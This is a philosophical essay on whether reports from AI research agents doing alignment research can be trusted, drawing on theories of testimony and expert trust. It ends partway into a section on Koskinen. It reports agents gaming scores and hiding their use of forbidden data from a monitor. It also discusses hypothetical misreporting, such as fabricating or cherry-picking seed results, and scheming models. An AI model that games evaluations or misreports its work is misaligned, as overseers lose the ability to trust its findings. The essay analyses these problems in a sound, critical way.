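# Testimony and expert trust applied to AI-produced alignment research

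## Accepting a research finding on someone's word

In philosophy, testimony is any statement that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may come to believe because the speaker made it. Textbooks, journal articles and remarks about the time all count, as does evidence given in court. People get most of their beliefs about science from testimony, and philosophers have long asked when such beliefs are reasonable. Some scientific testimony now comes from AI research agents, which are systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little human direction. Some of their reports concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend.

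In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a way to train the fault out of a small model, describe the method in a short paper, run the training and post the score. A typical best result came from a pool of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents produce far more methods than a human could check by rerunning them.

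A reader in the field who learns that one of these methods makes a model less deceptive could repeat that experiment in an afternoon with a graphics processor, but she will not repeat all of them. A reader outside the field could not repeat any. Both have to rely on the agent's paper, the score, and some assurances about how the score was produced. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training started, and a separate program did the scoring. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or hiding the use of forbidden benchmark data. That percentage counts only the cheating they caught, so readers have to take someone's word that the remaining runs were honest.

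Whether someone should accept a finding on another person's word depends on whether they would be justified in believing it, meaning that they would have adequate grounds, which a lucky guess lacks. A justified belief can still be false, and new evidence can remove or weaken its justification. Such evidence is called a defeater. Goldman (2001) gives an example in *Experts*. A driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone nearby calling out the make and colour of each passing car. He reasonably believes the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and is not facing the road. This does not show that any of the descriptions was false, but it removes his grounds for believing them.

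### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Philosophers disagree about what the driver's grounds were before he opened his eyes. Reductionists hold that believing testimony requires independent evidence of the speaker's reliability. Hume gives the classic statement of this view in *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argues that we learn which things are connected only by seeing them occur together, never by pure thought, and he sees no reason to exempt reports and the facts they report. Our confidence in witnesses therefore comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". In his view, we give people's word weight only because experience has taught us that they mostly remember well, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

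On this view, confidence in a report should depend on how often reports of that kind have been true. If they have always been true, the report amounts to proof, but a mixed record yields only a probability. Hume also says a hearer should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. An unusual fact needs stronger testimony than a common one. He thinks the Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost reasoned correctly, although the accounts were true.

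Anti-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief unless there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if people learned to believe others from experience, small children would be the most suspicious of all, but they are the most credulous. Tyler Burge put the view in its best-known modern form in 1993. His Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, entitles a person to accept anything that he understands and that someone presents to him as true, unless he has stronger reasons against it. Burge holds that experience neither creates nor strengthens this entitlement, so it does not rest on a generalisation about how honest people are. The final condition allows for defeaters, such as finding out that the speaker is blindfolded.

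Suppose a traveller arrives in a country whose people's habits she knows nothing about and asks a passer-by the way to the harbour. He points left. On Burge's principle, she may believe him straight away if nothing seems wrong. A reductionist thinks she first needs evidence that such answers are usually right. If her experience of asking for directions at home carries over to this country, she has that evidence. If she cannot tell whether it carries over, she should treat his answer as a suggestion worth trying, but not yet believe it. She will probably turn left on either view, but the two views disagree about whether she needs supporting evidence before she may believe him.

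The usual objection to reductionism is that nobody has enough of the evidence it requires. Adults, let alone children, have checked only a small fraction of what others have told them. Goldman is less sure that the objection succeeds. A small child mostly hears talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker sees them too. This might give the child decent early evidence that people speak about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the suggestion, because he thinks many conclusions hold whichever side is right. If a stranger in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether he turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If we have a default permission to believe what people say, evidence about the speaker can strengthen or defeat it. When two speakers contradict each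 other, such a default favours both equally, so it doesn't help the hearer choose between them.

### Epistemic dependence

Someone who believes that relativity theory is correct usually cannot check it, unlike the traveller, who can walk to the end of the street and look for water. Having to rely on another's knowledge because one cannot check the matter oneself is called epistemic dependence, and Hardwig (1985) sets out its structure in *Epistemic Dependence*. Person A has evidence that some proposition *p* is true. Person B has no evidence for *p*, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in *p* is then rational, though in an odd way, because B's reasons concern A's competence and inquiry and add nothing to the case for *p* itself. A chain of people who believe *p* on one another's authority is sound only if it ends with someone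 who has the evidence.

B has not performed the inquiry and may lack the competence to do so, or even the talent to acquire that competence. B may be unable to judge whether A's evidence is good, or even to understand it. Hardwig offers himself as an example: he failed to master first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support his belief in relativity. He still thinks the belief is rational. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions than someone who deferred.

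Hardwig argues that a layman who checks on his doctor by consulting other doctors lengthens the chain of dependence without escaping it, because B now depends on a third person, C, to vouch for A's grounds for *p*. In the experiment with the ten faults, the reader likewise relies on the monitor to vouch for the agent's code, and the monitor and the agent are instances of the same model.

Scientists are in the layman's position more often than the word "expert" suggests, and Hardwig argues that laymen's reliance on experts is essential to science. In a large physics collaboration, one group builds the detector, another calibrates it, another writes the analysis software and another handles the statistics. Each member believes the published number but has only part of the evidence for it, and trusts the others for the rest. (Many philosophers reserve the word "trust" for agents who can be answerable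 for letting others down, and say that we merely rely on a clock or a bridge.)

### Who counts as an expert

Hardwig thinks that a layman can expose only the more obvious quacks, because recognizing an expert generally requires an expert's knowledge. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have his own reasons for thinking that one expert's grounds are better than another's.

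He begins by defining an expert, in the strong sense, as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs about a domain and the skills or methods to apply it successfully to new questions. Being better informed than most people is not enough, because where nearly everyone is badly wrong, someone who avoids a few common errors is still not an expert. A reputation for expertise does not make someone an expert either. This definition ties expertise to truth. Hardwig had avoided doing so because, he argued, it is often impossible to say whose views are true, but people can often recognise who has carried out sustained and relevant inquiry.

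Later writers have questioned the link between expertise and truth. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend who immediately answers whatever he asks. Max can therefore form many true mathematical beliefs very reliably, even on new questions, but he is plainly no mathematician. Grundmann instead defines an expert as someone who has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and thereby reaches a sufficient level of competence. Goldman's mention of skills may be meant to exclude Max, but Goldman also allows an expert to consult external data banks, and it is hard to say exactly how that differs from calling a friend. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a language model with a search engine is an expert or only has access to what experts know.

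Goldman's novice/expert problem is then this: can someone who remains a novice make a justified choice between rival experts, without using any opinions of his own about their subject? He lists five sources of evidence that the novice might draw on:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to assess them, including formal credentials
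- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### What alignment research studies

Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend, and ways to check whether a given system does. The property that matters most is how a very capable model would act in a situation where it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely put the model in that situation to find out. Researchers therefore study alignment proxies, which are things they can measure in place of alignment itself. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples tests of honesty, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, and probes that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Someone then has to decide how much the proxy reveals about alignment.

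This decision is what Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a fuzzy task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they include working out what a proxy implies about alignment among these.

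A single project can contain both sorts of task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap it recovered: 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days. Scoring the methods is a crisp task, but how much the 0.97 implies about supervising stronger systems is a matter of judgement. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise, though they suspect their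 own adaptation of the method was at fault. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, acknowledges that the chosen problem was unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

### Proof claims, measured claims and safety judgements

An AI research agent might report any of three sorts of finding, and the grounds for believing it vary with the sort.

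A proof claim is a theorem with a proof. One proposal for supervising advanced AI, known as debate, has two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. An agent might report a theorem that the honest debater can always win under certain assumptions about the judge. The claim is crisp because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. But the proof cannot establish whether real judges satisfy those assumptions. Convincing proofs can also be false, and Bowkis and colleagues include such proofs among the errors that current models already make.

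A measured claim reports the size of a method's effect on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues express the effect on each benchmark as the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, where a perfect score is 1, has closed half the gap. The agents worked to raise the geometric mean of these fractions (the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions) over three to five benchmarks for the same fault. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of about 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent cannot make up for a neglected benchmark by doing well on the others. A measured claim might be that a certain training method closes a stated share of the gap on deception benchmarks for Gemma-2-2B,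 one of the small models in the study. That claim covers only those benchmarks and that model. Chen and colleagues also found that, for all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

A safety judgement is the conclusion that a given model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues describe one version, an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent might gather several hundred honesty tests, some probes of the model's internals and one or two theorems, and report that the risk is low. The report rests on measured claims and perhaps proof claims, but these don't determine how much weight each should get or how far they all depend on the same assumption. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every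 piece of evidence is correct.

A member of the public is a novice here. A human alignment researcher seems better placed, because she can judge the agent's reports against her own opinions about the subject. Goldman treats this as a different problem, in which one expert appraises another. Her appraisal is reliable only if her opinions are a good guide. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure, so someone who judged the agents' proposals by her own sense of what would work would have underrated some that succeeded. They describe some of the methods as alien. One of these scored each training example partly by whether its label matched the labels of its neighbours in the strong model's internal representation, then discarded the lower-scoring half of the data. It recovered 0.75 of the gap.

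Anthropic says the authors could still follow what the agents had done, but warns that later ideas may become much harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for systems well beyond human ability may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all. A researcher who receives such a proof, or a measurement from an experiment whose design she cannot assess, is in the same position as Hardwig was with relativity. She is already in that position for the safety judgement if Bowkis and colleagues are right that human judgement about what the proxies imply is systematically flawed.

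## Whether an AI's report deserves default acceptance

Suppose a colleague has trained a small model to be less deceptive and says, "the effect held in all five seeds". A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data, and researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to check whether the first result was luck. Most listeners would believe her without asking for the logs. Burge's Acceptance Principle permits this as long as nothing seems wrong, and a reductionist would justify it by the listeners' ample experience of colleagues. An AI research agent can write the same sentence in its paper, but it is much less obvious that a reader may accept it in the same way.

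### What a person's word rests on

When someone makes a statement like the colleague's, she usually believes it, was in a position to know it, and takes responsibility for it. Burge wouldn't count these regularities among the listener's reasons for accepting the statement. But a listener who learned that one of them had failed would have a defeater, so even an anti-reductionist's default is useful only where these regularities mostly hold.

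The assurance view bases trust in testimony mainly on the speaker's responsibility for what she says. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes it as the view that a hearer is justified by the relationship the exchange creates, in which the speaker guarantees that what she says is true. The view does not treat this guarantee as evidence. Richard Moran gave an influential statement of the idea in 2005. Someone who leaves a muddy footprint gives others evidence that she was in the garden, but someone who tells them so also gives them her word, and they can hold her to it. Álvarez and Espinosa object that people lie and make mistakes, so the view still has to explain when a guarantee is good enough to believe.

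### Testing the premises on an agent

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine might have states that aim at truth and respond to evidence, but that it could not be insincere. As Álvarez and Espinosa report his reasoning, a machine has broken down if its output does not match the state that normally produces it, whereas a person can lie without malfunctioning. If Williams were right, a reader deciding whether to accept a machine's report would need to know only that the machine was working properly and that its designers had built it to output truths.

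The agents that Chen and colleagues caught hiding their use of forbidden benchmark data fit this description badly, because it is hard to see what had broken down. Billy Wheeler has proposed that the capacity to deceive or withhold information, as the situation requires, is what makes something a testifier. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, doubted that the widely available chatbots of the time had this capacity. If research agents now have it, they are better candidates for being testifiers by Wheeler's criterion, but the same capacity gives readers less reason to believe them by default.

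An agent may be in a position to know what it reports in one sentence but not in the next. If it has run the training code five times and the five scores are in the text it is working from, it is as well placed as a human colleague. If two runs crashed and the agent fills in the missing scores with what such papers usually report, it isn't in a position to know them, though the sentence reads the same. A person who hasn't seen the results normally knows that she hasn't, which keeps her from reporting them, but a reader can't assume that anything similar restrains the agent. This matters less for a proof claim, since the grounds are in the proof itself. For a safety judgement, it is unclear whether anyone, human or AI, is well placed to know.

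The premise of responsibility fails most plainly. Sanford Goldberg holds that a testifier must be someone whom others can assess as rational and responsible. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes his observation that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn divide the requirement into three conditions. Listeners must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They think a language model could meet the first two conditions but not the last. If a model falsely reports that an effect held in all five seeds, the company that sells it may suffer, but the company didn't make the claim. If nobody has vouched for the claim, the assurance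 view gives the reader no justification for believing it, and she has to rely on evidence.

### Rival classifications

Philosophers have proposed several ways to classify the beliefs people get from AI systems. The classification a reader adopts determines what she needs to find out before believing an AI's report.

The simplest proposal is that AI output is testimony. Jennifer Lackey's definition seems to allow this, because it counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey certain information or if others reasonably take it to do so. The intention can't be essential, because historians learn from private diaries that were written for nobody. Lackey nevertheless reserves testimony for persons. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, by contrast, Weng Hong (2026) accepts AI testimony and rejects as unnecessary any category between human speech and instrument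 readings.

Someone who treats an agent's paper as testimony needs to know how often such papers are right, and how good she is at spotting the ones that are wrong. Iizuka gives a simple model of how these combine. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from the AI is true, and *b* the probability that the reader sorts a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

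P(true, given that she believes it) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 this comes to about 0.93, so a discerning reader can get good beliefs from a mediocre source. Adam Carter has defended an anti-reductionist view of ChatGPT by arguing that users filter its output in this way. But if the reader sorts no better than a coin toss (*b* = 0.5), the result is 0.6, the same as without filtering. A reader from outside alignment research probably sorts little better than that. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knows whether false statements from AI systems carry signs that people can detect. Hume thought hesitation was a reason to suspect a witness, but a fluent paper doesn't show hesitation.

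Goldberg's position leads to treating the belief as instrument-based, like a belief about the temperature formed by reading a thermometer. On Ernest Sosa's account of such beliefs, the instrument must be reliable in the circumstances, and the reader must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as a run of good readings or someone's recommendation. The reader needs to know what the output responds to, not whether its source is honest. A reader who takes a score straight from the scoring program that Chen and colleagues used is reading an instrument, but the agent's prose is harder to treat this way. Someone reading a thermometer turns the position of the mercury into a statement, and Freiman argues that theories of instruments barely address devices that produce the statement themselves.

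Freiman therefore proposes a new category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow someone to infer one. Second, an AI must generate the output and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. This rules out both a recorded station announcement and a phone reading out a brother's text message. Third, the hearer must experience the output much as she would the same statement from a person. Responsibility and trust then attach to the people and institutions behind the system.

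A research agent's paper can meet all three conditions and still be worthless. None of them concerns whether the output is true, which Freiman makes a separate requirement for knowledge, so the reader still has to find out who built the system and how well it works. Bell (2026) makes this complaint in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, and adds a counterexample. A student has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. Her professor sees that an AI wrote it, but learns something from it about Soviet media. This looks like a clear case of AI-testimony, but the student's choice may count as direct human involvement, which would exclude it. The same problem arises when a researcher picks one of a hundred write-ups her agents have produced.

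Iizuka's own taxonomy classifies beliefs by what the reader does. A reader who takes the output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who uses it as a clue and works out for herself what to believe treats it as an instrument. Someone who knows that a clock is ten minutes fast can still learn the time from it. So an instrument need not be accurate, but it must be stable, meaning that its output varies with the world in a constant way. The reader must also have good reason to think it stable, and a reliable way of correcting for its quirks. If an agent always reported twice the gain that a rerun would find, a reader who knew this could see "8 points" and believe 4. If it reported some runs faithfully and made up others, no fixed correction would work. Iizuka thinks AI systems are better suited than people to being treated as instruments, because millions of users can probe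 the same system and share what they find, and because it would be rude to treat a person this way. But a new version of the model may have new quirks, and readers would then have to work out new corrections.

Bell instead leaves the concept of testimony alone and models an AI as if it were a human testifier, using Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. If features such as a good track record make a human expert the right person to rely on, then an AI with matching features is the right thing to rely on too, provided no known difference between the two would stop those features from justifying reliance on the AI. This works well for choosing between two AI systems, because track records and signs of bias bear on the chance of being right in either case.

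The analogy with human testimony works less well for default acceptance. Bell lists sincerity as a human property with no counterpart in AI systems, and training on human feedback as an AI property with no counterpart in people. Both directly affect whether a hearer may believe a statement before knowing anything about its source. By Bell's own test, then, the analogy doesn't support extending the human default to AI. For any ground of trust, the reader would need to know what it depends on in people and whether the AI has that too.

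### Experts and ordinary witnesses

These classifications mostly treat an AI as either credible or not credible on everything, but a language model could arguably be a credible expert without being a credible ordinary testifier. People believe an expert because she is competent in a subject, which others can confirm by checking her answers. They believe an ordinary speaker about things nobody else can check, such as whether she locked the laboratory last night, because she was there and has no reason to mislead them. A model could have an excellent record on statistics questions and no comparable record of reporting what it did an hour ago. People usually trust a new research assistant to say which samples he labelled, even though they wouldn't ask him which statistical test to use.

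A scientific paper needs to be credible both as expert argument and as ordinary testimony. A statistician can check an agent's explanation of why a geometric mean suits its purpose better than an ordinary average, but the agent's report that it ran each seed once and kept every result is ordinary witness testimony.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) suggests that a model trained on text inherits the products of testimonial practice but not a participant's standing in it. Its training data include measurements that people repeated and explanations that teachers corrected, so its output can carry the effects of those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It depends on the corrections having aimed at truth, since a model trained on dense propaganda inherits patterns shaped by what persuaded people. It also stops when training stops. Live answerability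 requires a current route by which a new discrepancy between the output and the facts can change the output.

Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a calibrated assay with logs and standards, an error can be detected in many ways, whereas a model working only from text may give the figure just because such figures are typical of such reports. Reynolds predicts that general patterns survive training better than particulars like quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, and proposes experiments that could refute the account. An agent that runs code has an advantage over the text-only model, because a failed test can make it revise. But this supports a particular sentence only if the results affect what the agent writes there, and a model can run an experiment and then write a results paragraph that isn't based on it.

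### The norm that authors believe what they publish

Readers of a scientific paper ordinarily assume that its authors think it is true. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter (2022) defends this expectation as a norm. The norm covers the main thesis, the central evidence for it, the account of how the authors collected and analysed that evidence, and their descriptions of other people's views. It doesn't cover every sentence, since authors may argue from assumptions they reject.

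Buckwalter first argues that belief is a guide to truth. People can't believe things at will, and their beliefs tend to respond to evidence, so a claim is at least slightly more likely to be true if its author believes it. Following the norm also leads authors to match the strength of their claims to the strength of their evidence. Critics of the norm cite the physicist William Henry Bragg as a scientist who did good work by publishing what he didn't believe. In 1907 and 1908 he argued in print that X-rays were material, but privately he thought only that this was the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Buckwalter replies that Bragg hedged in at least some of his papers, as the norm requires.

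Critics including Alexandra Plakias, Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright think inquiry would go better without the expectation that authors believe what they publish. If a paper's worth lies in its arguments, the author's state of mind seems irrelevant, and reviewers can't see it anyway. This is most persuasive for proofs, since a valid proof is no worse if its author doubted it or if no author had any beliefs about it. But Buckwalter points out that in the sciences much of what researchers do never reaches the page, so readers have to trust that they did what they say and didn't leave out something else they did.

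An AI's paper loses the most here if no author believes its claims. Readers can no longer assume that somebody looked at the five results behind a measured claim and was convinced by them, and they lose a guide to how much confidence to place in a safety judgement. When a careful researcher writes that her tests "suggest" a low risk, readers can infer that she has doubts. In an agent's paper, the word may be there because such papers usually contain it.

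A human who signs the paper can restore some of what is missing. Reynolds names the language models that helped draft and edit the paper and accepts responsibility for every claim. That acceptance carries real weight for a philosophical argument, because the author can test each step by thinking about it. But if someone signs an agent's experimental paper after seeing only the write-up, her belief in it, however sincere, adds a link to the chain of dependence that Hardwig described without adding evidence about the experiment.

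### One sentence from three sources

When the colleague says that the effect held in all five seeds, her listener relies on her having looked at five results and on her meaning what she says. He would lose his grounds for believing her if he learned that she was on leave when the runs finished, or that she says the same about every experiment. A bug in her analysis code would also defeat his belief, even if she were honest.

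Now suppose a twenty-line script reads five scores from a file, compares each with the score of the untrained model, and prints the sentence if all five are higher. Nobody's sincerity is at issue, but a fault between the experiment and the printed words would defeat belief in the sentence. The script might be reading last week's file, or the training program might not use the seed, so that the five runs are one run repeated. The reader also needs to know what comparison the script makes, because it would print the sentence even if each score were only 0.001 higher.

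The agent can go wrong in all these ways, and in others. It might have run nine seeds and reported the best five, or run three and written "five" because five is usual. It might have described four clear gains and one small loss as an effect that held. Checking the code would be enough for the script but not for the agent, because the code produces the scores and a language model writes the sentence. A better check would be to change one score in the log so that the effect disappears, then have the agent write the paragraph again. If it wrote the same sentence, the sentence evidently didn't depend on the scores. The reader would then be in the same position as Goldman's driver after he saw the blindfold.

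### Should acceptance be the default?

One argument for default acceptance starts from how people already treat AI systems. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) observes that users challenge these systems, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. Petruzella argues that people who treat AI output as testimony on most subjects can't refuse to do so on others merely because a machine produced it.

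The other argument is that a reliable process is enough to justify believing a report. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sides with the reliabilist view that an AI system can produce justified outputs without intentions or an understanding of truth, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. Even Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", accepts that a passenger still has her basis for believing an announcement after she discovers that a machine is speaking. It would be odd to believe a graduate student's reports but doubt an AI agent's if the agent's were right more often.

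Neither argument establishes that an AI's report deserves default acceptance. Petruzella asks only for fair evaluation of what AI systems say and expressly does not ask for high confidence in it. People who challenge and correct AI output are also checking it. The appeal to reliability shows what would follow if the process behind a report were reliable, but it doesn't specify which process that is. An agent may be reliable when it copies a score from a log and unreliable when it sums up what forty scores imply about safety. The station announcement seems safe to believe because passengers have heard thousands of such announcements and then watched the trains arrive.

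Álvarez and Espinosa argue against default acceptance by imagining someone who believes a claim because the chatbot Bard made it. She says Bard is reliable because it has a good database, but she soon runs out of answers when asked how she knows that. They concede that questions about a human witness might go much the same way, but say the cases differ because of the norms people hold one another to.

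A stronger argument comes from what Petruzella calls the credibility trap. If training has shaped what a system says about itself, its statements may be products of the training and not reports of anything. Petruzella discusses statements about inner experience, but the reasoning extends to an agent's statements about its own conduct. If training has rewarded write-ups that describe robust effects, the agent will tend to describe robust effects whether or not it found them, and a reader will learn very little from "the effect held in all five seeds". Even a serious possibility that training had this result weakens the reader's grounds for accepting the report.

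The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists makes little practical difference here. The reductionist says that the reader can't tell whether her experience with other informants carries over to AI agents, so she needs evidence about how reliable such agents are when they make claims of this kind. The anti-reductionist says that she may believe the agent unless something seems wrong. But if she knows that such agents have cheated and concealed it, and that training may have shaped their reports, she already has a reason for doubt, or a defeater. To overcome it, she needs much the same evidence as the reductionist asked for, and careful testing might supply it.

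Burge and the reductionist still disagree about a reader who doesn't know how an AI agent's paper was produced. If she understands the paper, notices nothing odd and believes it, Burge's principle may entitle her to that belief, while the reductionist thinks she believed it too soon. Both would tell her to stop believing it once she learned how it was produced.

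## How accountability and interests bear on honesty

Scientists know that their colleagues sometimes make up results, but they still accept most of what they tell one another without asking for the logs. They can do so partly because a colleague caught lying faces consequences, and partly because they can often see when someone has a reason to lie. An AI research agent has no career to lose and no financial investments, so a reader who wants similar reassurance about its reports has to find out what, if anything, would deter it from lying or reveal a reason for it to lie.

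### Trust and reliance

In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by asking what happens when each goes wrong. Kant's neighbours supposedly told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but they couldn't have accused him of betraying them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. If he had promised to wake one of them for the mail coach, she would have trusted him to do it and could have held it against him if he forgot. On this account, only someone who can answer for his actions can properly be trusted, so people who speak of trusting a bridge may really be trusting its engineers.

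Hardwig argued in a second paper (1991) that science depends on trust of this morally loaded sort. Collaborators depend on one another's honesty as well as their competence, and he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Checking reduces how much trust a scientist needs but doesn't remove the need for it, because a colleague's records help her only if he kept them truthfully. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this position the necessary trust view and finds it widely accepted among philosophers who study the social side of scientific knowledge.

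### Choosing which errors to risk

A colleague can be honest and skilled and still produce results that others shouldn't use. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, argues that scientists also have to trust one another to strike an acceptable balance between different kinds of error. A method can indicate an effect that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other unless the researcher collects more data. A method can also fail to give any answer, and Wilholt calls the rate at which it produces definite answers for a given effort its power.

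He uses an HIV test to show why no single measure of reliability is enough. Suppose everyone in Germany takes a rapid test that catches every infection and wrongly flags 0.3% of healthy people. With 40,000 infected people in a population of 80 million, the test gives about 240,000 wrong results and is right 99.70% of the time. A fake test that always comes back negative gives only 40,000 wrong results and is right 99.95% of the time, but it misses every infection. A test for scheming models could mislead people in the same way, because if scheming is rare, a test that passes every model will be right about almost all of them.

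Balancing the errors requires a value judgement about how bad each would be. Scientists don't usually make that judgement for each study, because their field has conventions, such as treating 5% as the highest reasonable significance level. Wilholt thinks that having everyone keep to the same convention often matters more than which convention it is, because readers then don't have to guess how much each author minds each kind of error. Someone who trusts a result is therefore partly trusting the community that set the standards.

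An agent can follow such a convention exactly and still upset the balance of errors behind it. If it tests 150 useless methods at the 5% level, it should expect seven or eight to pass, far more false positives than a human team would get from testing three ideas. Safety judgements seem to have no comparable convention for how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one scheming model. An agent that makes a safety judgement therefore also makes a value judgement for the reader, who may not know what it was.

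### Reputation, sanctions and retraction

The simplest explanation of why scientists mostly deserve trust is that lying is against their interests. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* (Miller and Freiman) describes how Blais modelled scientific testimony in 1987 as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each scientist gains by misleading the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both mislead than if both tell the truth. Over many rounds, honesty is in a scientist's interest if the others play tit for tat, rewarding colleagues who were reliable last time and punishing those who weren't.

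Karen Frost-Arnold objects that much of scientific life doesn't fit this model. Some requests for information happen only once, some victims never learn that a colleague misled them, and a graduate student can hardly retaliate against the head of her laboratory. Hardwig added that institutions often fail to punish fraud, or punish it ineffectively. If scientists are mostly honest even in these cases, self-interest can't be the whole explanation, and their characters must be part of it.

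When sanctions do come, they can be severe. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who repeatedly fabricated data, lost his post, and journals retracted dozens of his papers. A retraction withdraws the claim, warns readers about the author's other work and shows colleagues what they could lose by fabricating data. The first two don't require a human author. The warning may even be more useful with an AI, because a fault in one copy of a model is likely to be present in every other copy. Deterring an AI is harder, because a model loses nothing when a journal retracts its false paper. Butlin and Viebahn thought language models fail to meet the condition of being open to sanction. The developer can train the next version to stop making such claims, which might work better than a threat, but training can only target falsehoods that someone has detected.

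Could better incentives make up for a lack of character? Desmond, in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, argues that they couldn't, even among humans. Default trust, in his sense, means believing a competent colleague unless one already holds an incompatible belief, because one doesn't doubt that she intends to tell the truth. He imagines a culture in which scientists care only about credit and everyone knows it. Each chooses from several versions of a claim, and the credit she can expect for a version depends on what happens when others try to replicate it:

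expected credit = *C*₁*P*(replicates) + *C*₂*P*(inconclusive) + *C*₃*P*(nobody tries) + *C*₄*P*(fails)

Here *C*₁ is the largest reward and *C*₄ the smallest. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 4, 1 and −10, and that someone will certainly attempt a replication. A sharp claim with a 60% chance of replicating and a 40% chance of failing has an expected credit of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A vaguer version might have a 15% chance of replicating, a 5% chance of failing and an 80% chance of an inconclusive result, for an expected credit of 1.5 − 0.5 + 3.2 = 4.2. The vague claim has the higher expected credit, and funding more replications wouldn't change that, since the example already assumes one.

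Desmond concludes that in such a culture a scientist could believe only claims that are important enough for someone to try to replicate and clear enough for a replication to refute. A measured result with published code can meet this standard. The claim that a model is safe to deploy is important enough, but no ordinary replication could clearly refute it. Human science isn't entirely like that culture, since default trust often works. An agent trained by reward may be more like the scientists in it, unless its training has also produced something that functions as character.

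### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen accepts the necessary trust view and argues that it clashes with the way scientists now use AI. Her argument has four premises:

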